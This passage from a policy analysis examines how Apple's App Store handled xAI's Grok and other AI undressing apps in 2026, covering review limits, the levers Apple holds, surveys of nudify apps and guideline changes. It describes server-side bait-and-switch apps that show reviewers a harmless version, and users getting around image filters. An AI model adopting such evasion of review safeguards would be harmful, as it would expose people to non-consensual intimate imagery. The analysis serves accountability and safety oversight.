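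Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a detailed account of Grok's filters would help people get around them, and a developer should have a chance to answer an accusation before Apple announces it. But Apple could have kept the details of the filters private and still disclosed that it had found a violation, which rule it had applied and when it expected a fix. The deadline would have mattered most, because it would have limited how long Apple could leave the app available without explaining itself.

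Independent checks can also work without full publicity. In the Texas lawsuit, Apple and Musk's companies kept their settlement from OpenAI and the public, but the judge could read it and decide whether secrecy was justified. No outsider is known to have reviewed the changes to Grok in the same way. Apple could have let an independent auditor test the revised app and publish only the result. It could also include its warnings to developers in its transparency report, along with how many apps stayed in the store after it found serious violations and how long each developer took to fix them.

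## What can an app store control in an AI image generator?

Apple's rejections and its warning all concerned the Grok app. The model that makes Grok's pictures runs on xAI's servers, so Apple cannot change it or switch it off. Apple can make the image generator harder to reach and can press xAI to change it.

### How App Review handles a model it cannot see

App Review checks a build, which is the finished program file for one version of an app. The process has four steps:

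1. The developer sends Apple the build, with notes on what is new. If the app needs a login, the developer supplies a working account and keeps its servers running so that reviewers can use every feature.
2. Automated tools scan the build and a reviewer tries the app. Apple (2025) put the workload at nearly 150,000 submissions a week in 2024. According to Apple's *App Review* page, 90 percent of submissions get an answer in less than 24 hours.
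3. Apple approves the build or tells the developer which guideline it broke. The developer can discuss the problem, submit a new build or appeal. Nearly 800,000 of the submissions Apple rejected in 2025 were updates, as Grok's were, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026).
4. The approved version appears in the store, and by default iPhones that already have the app install it automatically.

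A chatbot app's build contains the screens, the buttons and the code that sends requests. When someone asks the Grok app to alter a photo, the phone sends the photo and the request to xAI. Filters on xAI's servers can block the request before the model acts on it, or block the resulting picture before it goes back to the phone. xAI can replace the model, loosen a filter or put a feature behind a subscription without submitting anything to Apple. Two of the safeguards that X listed in April, "frequent model updates" and "prompt filters", can also be implemented on the servers.

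Apple's rules only partly cover changes to a model on a developer's server. Guideline 2.5.2 bars apps from downloading code that adds or changes features, but a new model on a server puts no new code on the phone. Guideline 2.3.1 requires developers to describe all new features and product changes "with specificity." That would cover a new image tool, and arguably a model that responds differently to the same button, but a developer who changes only the model submits nothing to Apple in which to describe the change. According to IBTimes India's *Apple blocked over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent App Store transactions*, Apple also uses AI to flag suspicious changes in updates, but this doesn't help when there is no update.

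Server-side control also speeds up repairs, so Apple's review times are no excuse for any delay in fixing the model.

Reviewers can also try only a small sample of the possible requests. If a model wrongly complies with a fraction *p* of requests to undress someone, a reviewer who makes *n* such requests, with independent results, will see at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In Reuters' second test of Grok, *p* was about 0.67, so a reviewer making three similar requests would have had about a 97 percent chance of seeing a failure. If the model failed once in 1,000 requests, a reviewer would have less than a 10 percent chance of seeing a failure in 100 tries, and would need about 3,000 tries to reach 95 percent. If users made 100,000 such requests a day, that model would still produce about 100 forbidden images.

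A few minutes of testing could have caught a failure as common as Grok's if reviewers had chosen the right requests, but such a short test cannot show that a model is safe at the scale people use it. Users also keep finding new ways around filters, so a model that passes one week may fail the next. Apple would learn more by asking developers for large-scale test results and repeating its own tests after approval.

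Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, argued that App Review cannot stop bait-and-switch apps and can only police deception afterwards. The same limit applies when a developer changes a model without deceiving anyone.

Apple's 2026 guideline revisions put more weight on what happens after an app is approved. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) quotes the language Apple added to guideline 1.2 in June. If Apple finds forbidden content, it will ask the developer to remove it and submit a plan to improve compliance. Depending on the developer's response, Apple may remove the app until the developer demonstrates improvements. "Egregious or repeated behavior" can lead to immediate removal and expulsion from Apple's developer program. Apart from that last penalty, this process is close to what Apple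 privately told xAI in January.

In October Apple extended guideline 1.2 to "AI content creation apps" and listed non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) among the problems they present, so it is fairly clear that the rule covers generated pictures. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Apple's announcement and its rulebook differ. In the announcement, Apple said apps must "proactively prevent and remove" such imagery. The rulebook requires a filter on what people post and makes developers responsible for removing violations. The difference matters for a private image generator, where a user can save a picture as soon as it appears and may never post it in the app.

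### Apple's levers, from mildest to most severe

| Lever | New users | People who already have the app | Developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject an update | Download the old version | Keep the old version | Continues |
| Raise the age rating | Adults unaffected; parental controls can block children | Parental controls can hide the app from children | Probably a small loss |
| Remove the app in one country | Cannot download it there | Keep it, but without updates | New sales through the app fall or stop there |
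| Remove the app everywhere | Cannot download it from the App Store | Keep it, but without updates | New sales through the app fall or stop worldwide |
| Stop in-app payments | Can download it but not subscribe inside it | Cannot start a subscription inside it | App Store income shrinks or ends; web sales continue |
| Close the developer account | Cannot download any of the developer's apps | Keep installed copies, but without updates | App Store income from all the developer's apps is at risk |

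Rejecting an update hurts a developer only if the developer needs to change the app itself, for example to change a button or payment option or fix a bug. A company that can improve its main product from its own servers can tolerate a blocked update for longer than most. MacRumors' *App Store Review Guidelines* page lists a report that Apple blocked updates for another kind of AI product, popular "vibe coding" apps, which write software from a user's description.

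Developers get an age rating by answering Apple's questions about their app, and Apple requires honest answers. A higher rating would have addressed one complaint about Grok, which the App Store had listed as suitable for 12-year-olds in July 2025. Age ratings have since become somewhat more effective because Apple introduced stricter age checks and limits on 18+ apps in several regions during 2026, according to *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines*, a blog post by FoxData, a company that serves app developers. But a rating only controls who uses the app, so it doesn't protect a woman whose picture an adult wants to alter.

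TikTok is the best guide to what removal does. Apple took it out of its US store on January 18, 2025, under the federal law against ByteDance's apps. iClarified's *Apple Confirms TikTok Ban in the U.S. With New Support Document* (2025) reproduced Apple's instructions to customers. Installed apps stayed on people's phones, but customers could not download them again after deleting them or restore them on a new phone. Customers also could not update the apps, make purchases in them or start subscriptions. Apple warned that the apps might work less well as its operating system changed.

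TikTok nevertheless stopped working for Americans that night because the company shut off the service itself. Fortune (2025) explained that removal from the stores alone would not have shut it off immediately. The company that runs the servers can end a service within minutes, but removal from a store only reduces the number of installed copies gradually.

That decline may be faster than it sounds. Apple says that in an average week in 2025, people downloaded about 930 million apps and redownloaded another 2.05 billion. After a removal, anyone who deleted Grok or changed phones could lose the app. But the people most determined to make abusive images would have a strong reason to keep it installed.

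Apple routinely removes apps from a single country's store when the government there demands it. In 2025 it removed 2,045 apps for this reason, 1,213 of them in Russia, and left each one available elsewhere. The store a customer sees normally depends on the country of their Apple account. For ByteDance's apps, Apple also blocked downloads and purchases by foreign visitors while they were in the United States.

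Apple has some ability to stop software from running, a harsher step than removing it from the App Store. IBTimes India reported that in one month Apple had blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps from outside the App Store and approved marketplaces. In 2008 Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, confirmed that the company could remotely disable an app on people's iPhones. None of Grok's critics asked Apple to do that. Disabling X would have taken a social network away from people who had already installed the app, including those documenting the abuse.

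Stopping payments would have had little effect on the images in January, because image generation in the Grok app was still free. xAI put it behind a subscription in March, so stopping payments now could keep some new users away from it. But xAI could still sell access from its own website. Apple's guidelines let people use an app with a subscription bought on the developer's website, provided the app sells the subscription too, and apps in the US store may link to outside payment pages. To prevent those sales, Apple would also have to suspend both permissions.

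Closing the developer account is the most severe penalty because it affects everything the developer publishes. Apple closed 193,035 accounts in 2025, 333 of them over export controls and the rest under its contract's fraud clause. Developers appealed 10,127 closures, and Apple restored 499 accounts. "Fraud" may cover more than stolen money, since PhotoMagic's termination notice cited the same clause for repeated violations of the guidelines. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, as writing that the clause was once only for real fraud. Shoemaker said App Review itself had begun issuing these terminations around the middle of 2026, with no apparent oversight.

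The fraud clause was a poor fit for xAI, because nobody had accused the company of disguising what Grok did and it openly advertised a "Spicy Mode." Apple has also met resistance when closing a developer's account would have affected more than the disputed app. After Apple removed Fortnite in 2020, a federal judge let the company keep the game out of the store but temporarily barred it from cutting off Unreal Engine, Epic's software that many other developers used to build games.

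### The same photo by three routes

Suppose a man with an iPhone has a photo of a clothed colleague and wants Grok to show her in a bikini. He can make the request in three places.

If a user asks Grok to alter a woman's photo in the X app, her followers may see the result. The Grok app and the Grok website, which the user can open in Safari, return the image privately. xAI's models generate the image in all three cases, although the filters may differ.

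| Apple's action | X app | Grok app | Grok website in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a Grok update | No effect | Existing version still works | No effect |
| Raise both apps' age ratings | Can block some children | Can block some children | No effect |
| Remove only the Grok app | No effect | Works if already installed | No effect |
| Remove only the X app | Works if already installed | No effect | No effect |
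| Stop payments in both apps | No new subscriptions inside the app | No new subscriptions inside the app | No effect |
| Close both developer accounts | Works if already installed | Works if already installed | No effect |

If the man already has both apps, no action in the table stops him completely unless he needs a subscription and refuses to buy it on the web. If he has neither, Apple can keep both from him, but he can still use Grok's website or X's. Parents can block particular sites on a child's iPhone, but Apple doesn't review the web as it reviews apps. In its guidelines, Apple even recommends the web to developers whose ideas don't suit the store, saying, "For everything else there is always the open Internet."

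Removing the apps would still have some effect, though the website limits it. Many people use whatever is on their home screen, and the App Store's charts were bringing Grok new users throughout the scandal. Having to use the website instead would probably discourage casual users more than determined ones, and much of the January surge seemed to come from people casually copying a joke they had seen on X. There is no published count of how Grok's image requests divided between the apps and the web, so the size of this effect is unknown.

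Apple could affect the website only indirectly. If the threat of losing the app had led xAI to change a model or filter that all three routes shared, the man's request would have failed everywhere. If xAI had instead filtered only requests from the iPhone app, Apple could have approved the app while the website kept producing the same picture.

For the colleague, removing the X app would not delete the picture or stop people on computers and Android phones from seeing it. If she lost access to the app, she might even find it harder to notice and report the picture.

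### Android and alternative distribution

Google has similar control over its Play Store, but Android users can also install apps from other stores or a developer's website. When Apple and Google both removed Fortnite in August 2020, new players could still get the game from Epic on Android but not on iPhones. If both companies had removed Grok, xAI could have offered Android users the app from its own site the same day. Google's decision would still have mattered because most people install apps from the store that comes with their phone.

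On iPhones, developers can distribute apps outside the App Store only in some places. In the European Union, they can use alternative marketplaces or their own websites, and in Japan they can use alternative marketplaces. Apple still checks these apps in a narrower process called notarization, and its guidelines mark which rules apply. The April 2026 edition did not mark the ban on pornography in 1.1.4 or the moderation duties in 1.2. An app that Apple removed under either rule could therefore, in principle, have returned to iPhones in the European Union through a marketplace or the developer's website.

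In February 2025 AltStore PAL, an alternative app marketplace in the EU, began offering Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography, after Apple had notarized it. Apple said it did not approve of the app and worried about the risk to children, but that EU rules required it to allow the distribution.

The rules are slightly less clear for chatbots. Guideline 4.7 applies to notarized apps and requires chatbot software to comply with "these Guidelines," so Apple could argue that the content rules apply to chatbots after all. However, the part of 4.7 that requires filtering and reporting lacks the notarization mark, which suggests that Apple did not mean to impose those duties outside its store.

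In October 2026, Apple extended its restrictions on alternative distribution to block apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation, as Rechsteiner (2026) reported in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. This could apply to an image generator that makes child sexual abuse material (CSAM), if Apple decided it facilitated exploitation. The change does not mention non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults, which made up most of the complaints about Grok.

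Closing a developer's account restricts distribution more than removing an app does, because developers also need Apple's agreement and notarization to use alternative channels. In March 2024, Apple closed the account of Epic's Swedish subsidiary, which blocked Epic's plan for an iPhone game store in Europe. Apple reversed the decision within days, after EU officials questioned it.

### What happened to Tumblr

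Apple removed Tumblr from the App Store on November 16, 2018. Tumblr first described the problem vaguely, then said a routine audit had found CSAM that was missing from the industry database it used to screen uploads. Tumblr deleted the material, but the app stayed out of the store for weeks. On December 3, Tumblr said it would ban nearly all adult content from December 17. The app returned to the store that month.

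Losing its iPhone app probably hastened Tumblr's decision to ban a large part of its content, rather than causing it. The ban followed within weeks, which makes Apple look very powerful, but former staff told reporters that Tumblr had been planning it for months, partly because its owner, Verizon, wanted to sell more advertising.

The ban covered much more than the problem that had led to the removal. Tumblr's automated filter flagged harmless pictures, and artists, sex workers and LGBTQ communities lost blogs they had kept for years. Visits to the site fell by almost 30 percent between December and February, according to the analytics company Similarweb. Verizon sold Tumblr in August 2019, reportedly for less than $3 million, six years after Yahoo had paid $1.1 billion for it. Tumblr had been losing value long before 2018, so the ban explains only part of the drop in price.

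Apple's influence over Tumblr outlasted the dispute. In 2022 Matt Mullenweg, head of Tumblr's new owner, Automattic, wrote that a permanent ban from the App Store would probably force Tumblr to shut down. He also wondered why Apple allowed explicit material on Twitter, as X was then called, and guessed that it was too big to block. That was speculation by a competitor, but Apple does have less bargaining power over X than over Tumblr, whose dependence on the App Store was more one-sided.

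### What happened to Parler

Parler was a social network popular with Trump supporters. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Apple gave it 24 hours to submit a plan for better moderation, found the answer inadequate and removed the app on January 9. Google had removed it the day before. Amazon then stopped hosting the service, which took the website offline too.

Parler went offline because Amazon stopped hosting it. Apple's removal of the app alone would have left installed copies and the website working. Parler found another host and brought its website back in mid-February, but Apple rejected its first attempt to return to the App Store. In April Apple told two Republican members of Congress that it had accepted Parler's proposed changes, and the app returned on May 17.

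Parler satisfied Apple partly by hiding posts in its iPhone app that its software had labeled as hate speech. People on the website could still choose to see those posts, so Apple's pressure changed what its store distributed without removing the content from the service. Even a temporary removal from the store hurt the company. By the time Parler satisfied Apple, it had lost more than four months of growth and dismissed its chief executive.

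### How X and Grok differ

xAI had less to fear from a shutdown like Parler's. It runs its own large data centers, and no single hosting company was in a position to take Grok offline as Amazon had done with Parler. It also had a wealthy owner and a website that worked without Apple. A removal would have cost the Grok app new users at a time of rapid growth, which is real leverage, but it would not have threatened the company's survival as it might have threatened Tumblr's.

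Compliance would also have been easier for xAI than it was for Tumblr. Tumblr had to find forbidden pictures among years of posts by millions of people, and its filter missed some of them and flagged pictures that were allowed. xAI could have suspended photo editing, which would have temporarily blocked some harmless edits without removing anything users had already posted. The images already on X would still have needed a cleanup like Tumblr's.

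Removing the Grok app would not have affected the public images on X, whereas removing X would have put pressure on the part of the service where most of the known victims appeared, but would have harmed other users more. Apple could have removed the Grok app first and kept the removal of X as a threat.

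## How well has Apple kept undressing apps out of the App Store?

Grok was a hard case for App Review because it had many lawful uses and a powerful owner. Smaller undressing apps are a better test of Apple's gatekeeping, since Apple says it has long prohibited them and removing them carries little risk for the company. In 2026 Apple removed many of these apps soon after outsiders identified them. It was much worse at finding them itself, and its search results and ads sometimes led people to them.

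### Three surveys of the App Store

Most of the evidence comes from three investigations by the Tech Transparency Project, an American advocacy group. The first, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, appeared on January 27, near the end of the Grok crisis. Researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tested dozens of the top results, plus dozens more apps from a list that CNBC supplied. They uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional, clothed women, then asked each app to undress the woman or put her face on a nude body. They used only free features, so for apps that offered none, they could see only which templates the home screen advertised.

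The group found 47 undressing apps in the App Store and 55 in Google's Play Store. Because 38 were in both, there were 64 different apps, although the group later described them as more than 100. People had downloaded the apps over 705 million times, and the analysis firm AppMagic put their lifetime revenue at $117 million.

Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and had warned other developers that they risked removal if they did not fix the violations. The Tech Transparency Project counted 27 removals. These apps are the closest available comparison with Grok, because Apple was dealing with both in the same month. Apple removed more than half of them and gave some of the other developers the kind of warning it gave xAI. It has not explained how it chose between removal and a warning.

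The second investigation, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, followed on April 15. This time the researchers used new accounts, entered seven search terms and tested the first ten results for each. The App Store returned 46 different apps, of which 18, or 39 percent, could undress the woman in the test picture. In Google's store, 20 of 49 could, or 41 percent. These are percentages of the apps that someone searching for an undressing app would find, not of all the apps in either store.

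Apple was also promoting some of the apps. In three of the searches, the first result was an ad for an undressing app, and Apple sells and places those ads itself. Its autocomplete suggestions led to nine undressing apps, some of them highly explicit. Apple declined to comment but removed 15 apps after the group and Bloomberg shared their findings.

Grok was the first result in several of these searches. The researchers tested its iPhone and Android apps, found that both refused to remove women's clothes, and left Grok out of their count. This was a clear improvement from January, at least for direct requests.

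xAI's technology still undressed a test subject through another company's app, however. The app notified users that xAI might process their pictures, and then produced a topless image on request. Its developer, in Tokyo, told the Tech Transparency Project that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content." The developer tightened the moderation settings and kept using Grok. This was a single test, but it suggests that the limits xAI had put on its own app did not automatically apply to developers who built other apps on Grok. Apple could reject those apps one at a time, but it would have to find each of them first.

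In a separate study, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown manually tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores, a category that developers market as harmless fun. According to Indicator's report on their working paper, 109 of the apps could make nonconsensual nude images, another 16 refused only some attempts, and the remaining 30 passed.

### Accounts for a 13-year-old

The largest survey, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), came out on October 19. The researchers set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy in the United States, with parental controls on one account in each pair. They tested the first 15 results for each of 14 search terms, and this time they also paid for some features.

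The four accounts could reach 135 different undressing apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) gives the results for each account:

| Test account | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| No parental controls | 61 apps | 47 apps |
| Parental controls on | 24 apps | 51 apps |

Apple's controls therefore made a substantial difference, while Google's made none in this test. The remaining 24 apps got through because of their age ratings, which depend on what developers tell Apple about them. The researchers, acting as the boy's parents, approved every download that the store presented as suitable for his age. So the test mainly showed that ratings can mislead a careful parent. It did not show a way around parental approval for downloads. The researchers did find a flaw in payments, since the parent's account received no alert when they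 bought subscriptions with gift cards. Apple said the purchases should have required approval and that it was investigating.

One App Store app rated for ages four and up produced a fully nude image from a simple written request, according to Képernyőidő's *Négyéveseknek is ajánlott volt olyan alkalmazás, amellyel hamis meztelen képeket lehet készíteni* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey. After the researchers contacted the developer, the developer tightened the app's filters and asked for a higher age rating. The researchers also saw ads for 13 undressing apps on the Apple accounts, though they could not always tell whether Apple or an outside advertising network had supplied the ads.

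Apple disputed the count. Its spokesperson Adam Dema told the Guardian that some of the apps were mainstream editing tools that "do not have nudification or deepfake capabilities," according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026). Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an undressing app. The researchers included any app that could replace a woman's clothes with a bikini or lingerie, but Apple does not think this ability alone is enough, according to Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026).

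Both positions have some merit. A general image editor that can put someone in a swimsuit differs from one that advertises nude pictures of classmates. EconoTimes noted that the researchers did not specify how many of the 135 apps could produce full nudity. But a bikini picture made from a stranger's photograph can humiliate her, as it did many of the women in January.

The three surveys cannot show whether the number of undressing apps grew during the year, because the October researchers used more search terms, tested more results and paid for features they had been unable to try before. Apple had also made one visible change by then, blocking searches for five of the most explicit terms, including "nudify," which had returned such apps in the spring. More general searches for AI photo and video tools still led to undressing apps.

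### What the $3.9 billion counts

The widely repeated figure of $3.9 billion also comes from the October survey, where the Tech Transparency Project gave it as AppMagic's estimate of the 135 apps' global revenue. Sherman wrongly described it as Apple and Google's combined revenue from undressing apps "such as Grok." Apple and Google receive only a commission of up to 30 percent, so by that estimate their combined share was at most about $1.2 billion.

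Most of even that smaller sum probably did not come from undressing people. The total covers everything the apps earned, including from ordinary editing. Képernyőidő reported that the list included CapCut and Picsart, two popular general-purpose editors, and thought Apple was right to object to the label in such cases. The presence of such editors would also help explain how the total could be 32 times the $122 million that the group reported in April, and is a much likelier reason than a surge in demand for undressing apps over six months.

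It is unclear whether the October total includes Grok. The Tech Transparency Project did not mention Grok among the main findings and had left it out in April. Including it would hardly change the result, since its estimated App Store fees for 2025 imply that customers spent at most the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The earlier figures are a better guide to what the stores earn from these apps, though they also include harmless uses. A 30 percent commission on $122 million is less than $37 million, earned over the apps' whole lifetime and split between two companies. Apple also earned an unknown amount from ads. The Tech Transparency Project suggested that this income might explain why the stores had not been more vigilant, but that is unconvincing because the sums are so small for Apple. A more plausible reason is the cost of proper checks, which Apple would have to apply to far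 more apps than the ones that break its rules.

### Removals, and who prompted them

On July 16, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google formal demands to stop offering certain undressing apps. He named eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). The eight were in Apple's store even though Apple had already carried out two rounds of removals that year. Two days after the demands, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reported that Apple had removed several apps.

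| When | Who identified the apps | Apps in the App Store | Removed by Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project and CNBC | 47 | 27 or 28 |
| April | Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg | 18 in the main searches, plus others through suggested searches | 15 |
| July | San Francisco | 8 | Several |
| By September 28 | Tech Transparency Project | 61 to 85 | 25 |
| November | WIRED | Unknown | 19 |

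In the September row, Apple had removed between 29 and 41 percent of the apps that the two Apple accounts could reach. The figure is a range because the overlap between the accounts is unknown. This row is the best evidence in Apple's favor, because the removals came about two weeks before the researchers asked the company for comment. Apple may have found those apps itself or been following up earlier complaints.

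The removals in January, April and November covered at least 61 apps and followed inquiries from a handful of journalists and researchers, who had used ordinary phones and a list of search terms. That is about a sixth as many apps as the 360 Apple removed in all of 2025 under its ban on sexual and pornographic content.

These figures don't count the undressing apps that Apple rejected. App Review may have blocked thousands before anyone could download them, but Apple does not publish the number, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share gets through. The surveys do show that enough got through for a child's account to find dozens.

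Removed apps can also keep working on phones that already have them. All the apps that Apple and Google had removed by September 28 still worked on the researchers' phones. The Guardian reported a similar case in Pennsylvania, according to a summary by Bot Mutiny. In December 2025, Morgan Dorfman learned that a student at her daughter's high school was using an image-editing app to make sexual videos from pictures of her daughter and five other girls. Police later charged the student with harassment. When Dorfman went back to the App Store to take screenshots for other parents, the app was gone, but her own copy still worked and she was still paying for the subscription.

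The app had apparently stayed in the store for months after Dorfman learned of the videos. In the Tech Transparency Project's spring tests, Apple ran an ad for an app of the same name, and that app depicted a clothed woman as topless.

### The network of disguised apps

The surveys could find only apps that revealed what they did to anyone who tried them. On November 2, WIRED reported on a network that hid its purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) describes the network as more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many claiming to offer everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaching. Under certain conditions, the apps instead opened a tool that put people from uploaded photographs into explicit scenes, including scenes of sexual violence.

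Paul Bouchaud, the AI Forensics researcher who had analyzed Grok's output in January, examined the network's code and found that the operator's servers controlled which version each user saw. An Apple reviewer could therefore find nothing wrong with such an app and approve it, while a customer with the same build saw a different version.

Ads on Facebook and Instagram brought people to the apps. Meta, which owns both, told WIRED that it had banned the operator in 2025. Such ads extended beyond this network. In July the Tech Transparency Project reported thousands of undressing-app ads that carried the name of one of Meta's main advertising partners in China.

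Some later accounts have overstated the number of apps. Sherman described "a network over 400 apps," but the total included websites. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) mentioned both apps and websites and traced them to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 apps, the only firm indication of how many of the 400 were in its store.

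Even 19 is a serious failure, because the operator's network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week, according to the WIRED extracts that Tsai quoted. Customers could pay with Apple Pay. A single disguised app is hard to catch in a short review, but a large group of related apps gives Apple more evidence, such as shared code, servers and payment details. Bouchaud linked the apps from outside the company. Apple was better placed to do so because it also had the developers' account records and the history of every submission.

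### The rule changes of October 16

Apple revised the App Review Guidelines on October 16, after the October survey ended but before it was published. The Tech Transparency Project noted that it had asked Apple for comment three days earlier. The inquiry may have hurried the announcement, although Apple is unlikely to have drafted the new rules in only three days.

Apple changed guideline 1.2, on user-generated content, and added guideline 2.5.19, on bait-and-switch apps. In its announcement, Apple wrote that pornographic material "has long been prohibited" and that the prohibition covered apps that make sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. It did not present either change as a new ban on undressing apps.

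The announcement and the text of guideline 1.2 differ in several ways, as Rijo showed by comparing them.

| Subject | Apple's announcement | Text of guideline 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| NCII | Content that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" | One of the "particular challenges" that such apps present |
| AI | Covers imagery "generated using AI tools" | Covers "AI content creation apps" as a category |
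| Developers who fail to act | Risk breaking the Developer Code of Conduct "and being removed from the App Store" | "May be considered in violation of the Developer Code of Conduct" |

The guideline is weaker than the announcement on the central point, preventing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It lists NCII alongside copyright infringement and anonymous bullying, and keeps essentially the same four safeguards as before. It makes filters compulsory but omits the announcement's plain instruction to prevent NCII. It lets Apple remove an app or expel its developer, though in most cases only after asking for a fix.

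If the two documents conflict, developers will presumably follow the guideline, because App Review cites it when rejecting an app. Apple could settle the matter by copying the sentence from its announcement into the guideline.

Guideline 2.5.19 is narrower and restates the ban on apps that behave one way during review and another afterwards. The Tech Transparency Project quoted the guideline's reference to "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features." Apple had already required developers to describe new features, so the main effect is to give this kind of deception its own guideline number, which makes it easier to cite in a rejection or count in a transparency report.

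The first public test of the new rule came 17 days later, when WIRED published its investigation. The disguised apps were still available. Apple may have needed more time to check the apps already in its store, but the rule gave its reviewers no new way to see what those apps concealed.

### What guideline 1.2 now means for Grok

Grok stayed in the App Store after the changes. The Grok app is plainly an AI content creation app, so xAI can no longer argue that guideline 1.2 covers only what users write or upload.

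It is less certain which pictures xAI has to block. In the announcement, Apple described undressing apps as ones that create "sexually explicit images" of real people. If Apple reads NCII the same way, the new language might not cover a picture of a stranger in a bikini. Most of the images researchers counted on X in January were of that kind. Apple's response to the October survey suggests that it does read NCII this way. Apple could still act against such pictures under guideline 1.1, as it could have in January.

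An app can also fail occasionally without breaking the rule. A developer breaks it by lacking suitable safeguards or by not correcting violations "after notice." xAI could satisfy the second condition by fixing each problem that Apple raised, even if users soon found another way to make the same pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's September finding that Grok was still generating banned content would give Apple a reason to send notice. Whether Apple has done so is unknown, as it was in January.

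Guideline 2.5.19 is a poor fit because xAI advertised Grok's sexual features openly. It might apply if xAI promised Apple certain restrictions and then deliberately relaxed them on its servers without disclosing the change. An ordinary filter failure would not qualify.

The rules also put the duty on whoever publishes an app. If another developer's app uses xAI's model to undress people, that developer, not xAI, answers to Apple for it and can lose its account. Apple could still raise the matter with xAI as a condition of keeping Grok in the store, but the new wording does not require Apple to do so.

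### Old bans and missing enforcement

The most common criticism of the changes is that Apple rewrote rules it had failed to enforce. Sherman, of UltraViolet, called the changes "the floor, not the ceiling" and pointed out that Apple's policies already prohibited the apps. Tsai thought Apple's announcement proved the point, because it admitted that the apps were already against the guidelines and offered stronger guidelines as the solution.

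The record in 2026 largely supports them. Researchers found apps that broke existing rules, and Apple removed many of them under those rules. None of the investigations found an app that Apple had to leave in place because no rule applied. Apple's difficulty was detecting the apps, and rewording the rules does little to help with that.

Sherman overstated the case by describing the October revision as the only change Apple had made since April. Apple had added enforcement steps to guideline 1.2 in June and was blocking explicit searches by the autumn. Clearer rules can also help honest developers. The developer in Tokyo did not seem to know what Grok could produce. Another, in Poland, told the Tech Transparency Project in January that its dress-up app "should not behave in this way" and released a stricter Android version the same day, though the iPhone version needed more work. Rules that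 explicitly mention AI tools and NCII might lead developers like these to test their filters before outsiders do.

Warnings have had some effect, too. In the spring, the Tech Transparency Project retested three apps that had made nude images in January. All three now refused to make them but still put the woman in a bikini. Grok had changed similarly. The retests appear to have been on Android, so Google's enforcement or the publicity may explain the changes. Still, the results suggest that developers can remove the worst features without losing their apps.

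Apple says it reviews every app and acts when developers deceive it. "We prohibit nudify apps on the App Store," it told the Tech Transparency Project, and said it removes developers who add such features after review, which it called "a malicious tactic." The network WIRED uncovered fits that description, but other apps advertised undressing on their home screens or undressed a test picture in response to a single plain request, and a reviewer could have discovered either kind in minutes.

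### Developers who may be innocent

Shoemaker, the former head of App Review, has made almost the opposite complaint, that Apple now expels developers without proving they did anything dishonest. In posts that Tsai quoted in November, Shoemaker described an AI photo developer whose account Apple had moved to terminate for manipulative or misleading behavior. According to Shoemaker, the developer had done none of the things Apple listed as examples, and the notice "names no app, no build, no date, and no screenshot."

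Shoemaker, who wrote the guidelines, said he kept them vague on purpose so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and dishonest developers could not exploit the exact wording. He argued that vague guidelines work only if reviewers tell developers what they saw. He wrote that "the gray area becomes a trap" when a developer can lose every app it owns over a misreading.

His other concern is that App Review now issues these terminations itself. A fraud team used to handle them, and it had no stake in how much work a developer caused for reviewers. Now, he wrote, the people annoyed by a developer's tenth resubmission also decide whether that developer was dishonest. Shoemaker knows the old system firsthand, but his account of the new one rests on the cases he has seen and his own inferences, and he gave no count of wrongful terminations. Apple's published figures stop at the end of 2025,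 so they don't settle the matter. That year Apple restored about one account for every 20 appeals, which could mean that it made few mistakes or that it rarely admitted them.

Innocent developers are at risk whenever Apple searches for something rare, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 1,000 of the roughly nine million submissions in a year hide an undressing tool, and that an automated check catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 900 submissions that hide the tool and about 9,000 that don't. Apple could use such a check to decide which apps to examine more closely, but if it closed accounts based on the flags alone, it would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

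Both complaints can therefore be true. Apple can miss hundreds of apps that hide what they do and also punish developers who hide nothing, especially if it responds to each scandal by raising the penalty. Harsher penalties may deter an established company with many apps to lose, but they matter much less to an operator who can publish dozens of apps a week and treats each account as disposable.

Apple could reduce both kinds of error by using ordinary customer accounts to test more apps after approval, and by showing developers the evidence before it closes their accounts. Shoemaker's criticism would be much weaker if a team outside App Review had to confirm each termination, as the fraud team once did. None of these measures would require another change to the guidelines on undressing apps.

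## Can courts, regulators or lawmakers make Apple act?

Authorities have acted much more often against Grok's developer than against Apple for distributing the app. By early December 2026, no court or regulator was known to have ordered Apple to remove or restrict Grok. The main obstacle in the United States is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from many claims about other people's content. That protection looks weakest against claims about Apple's payment system and its own safety promises.

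### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits against xAI

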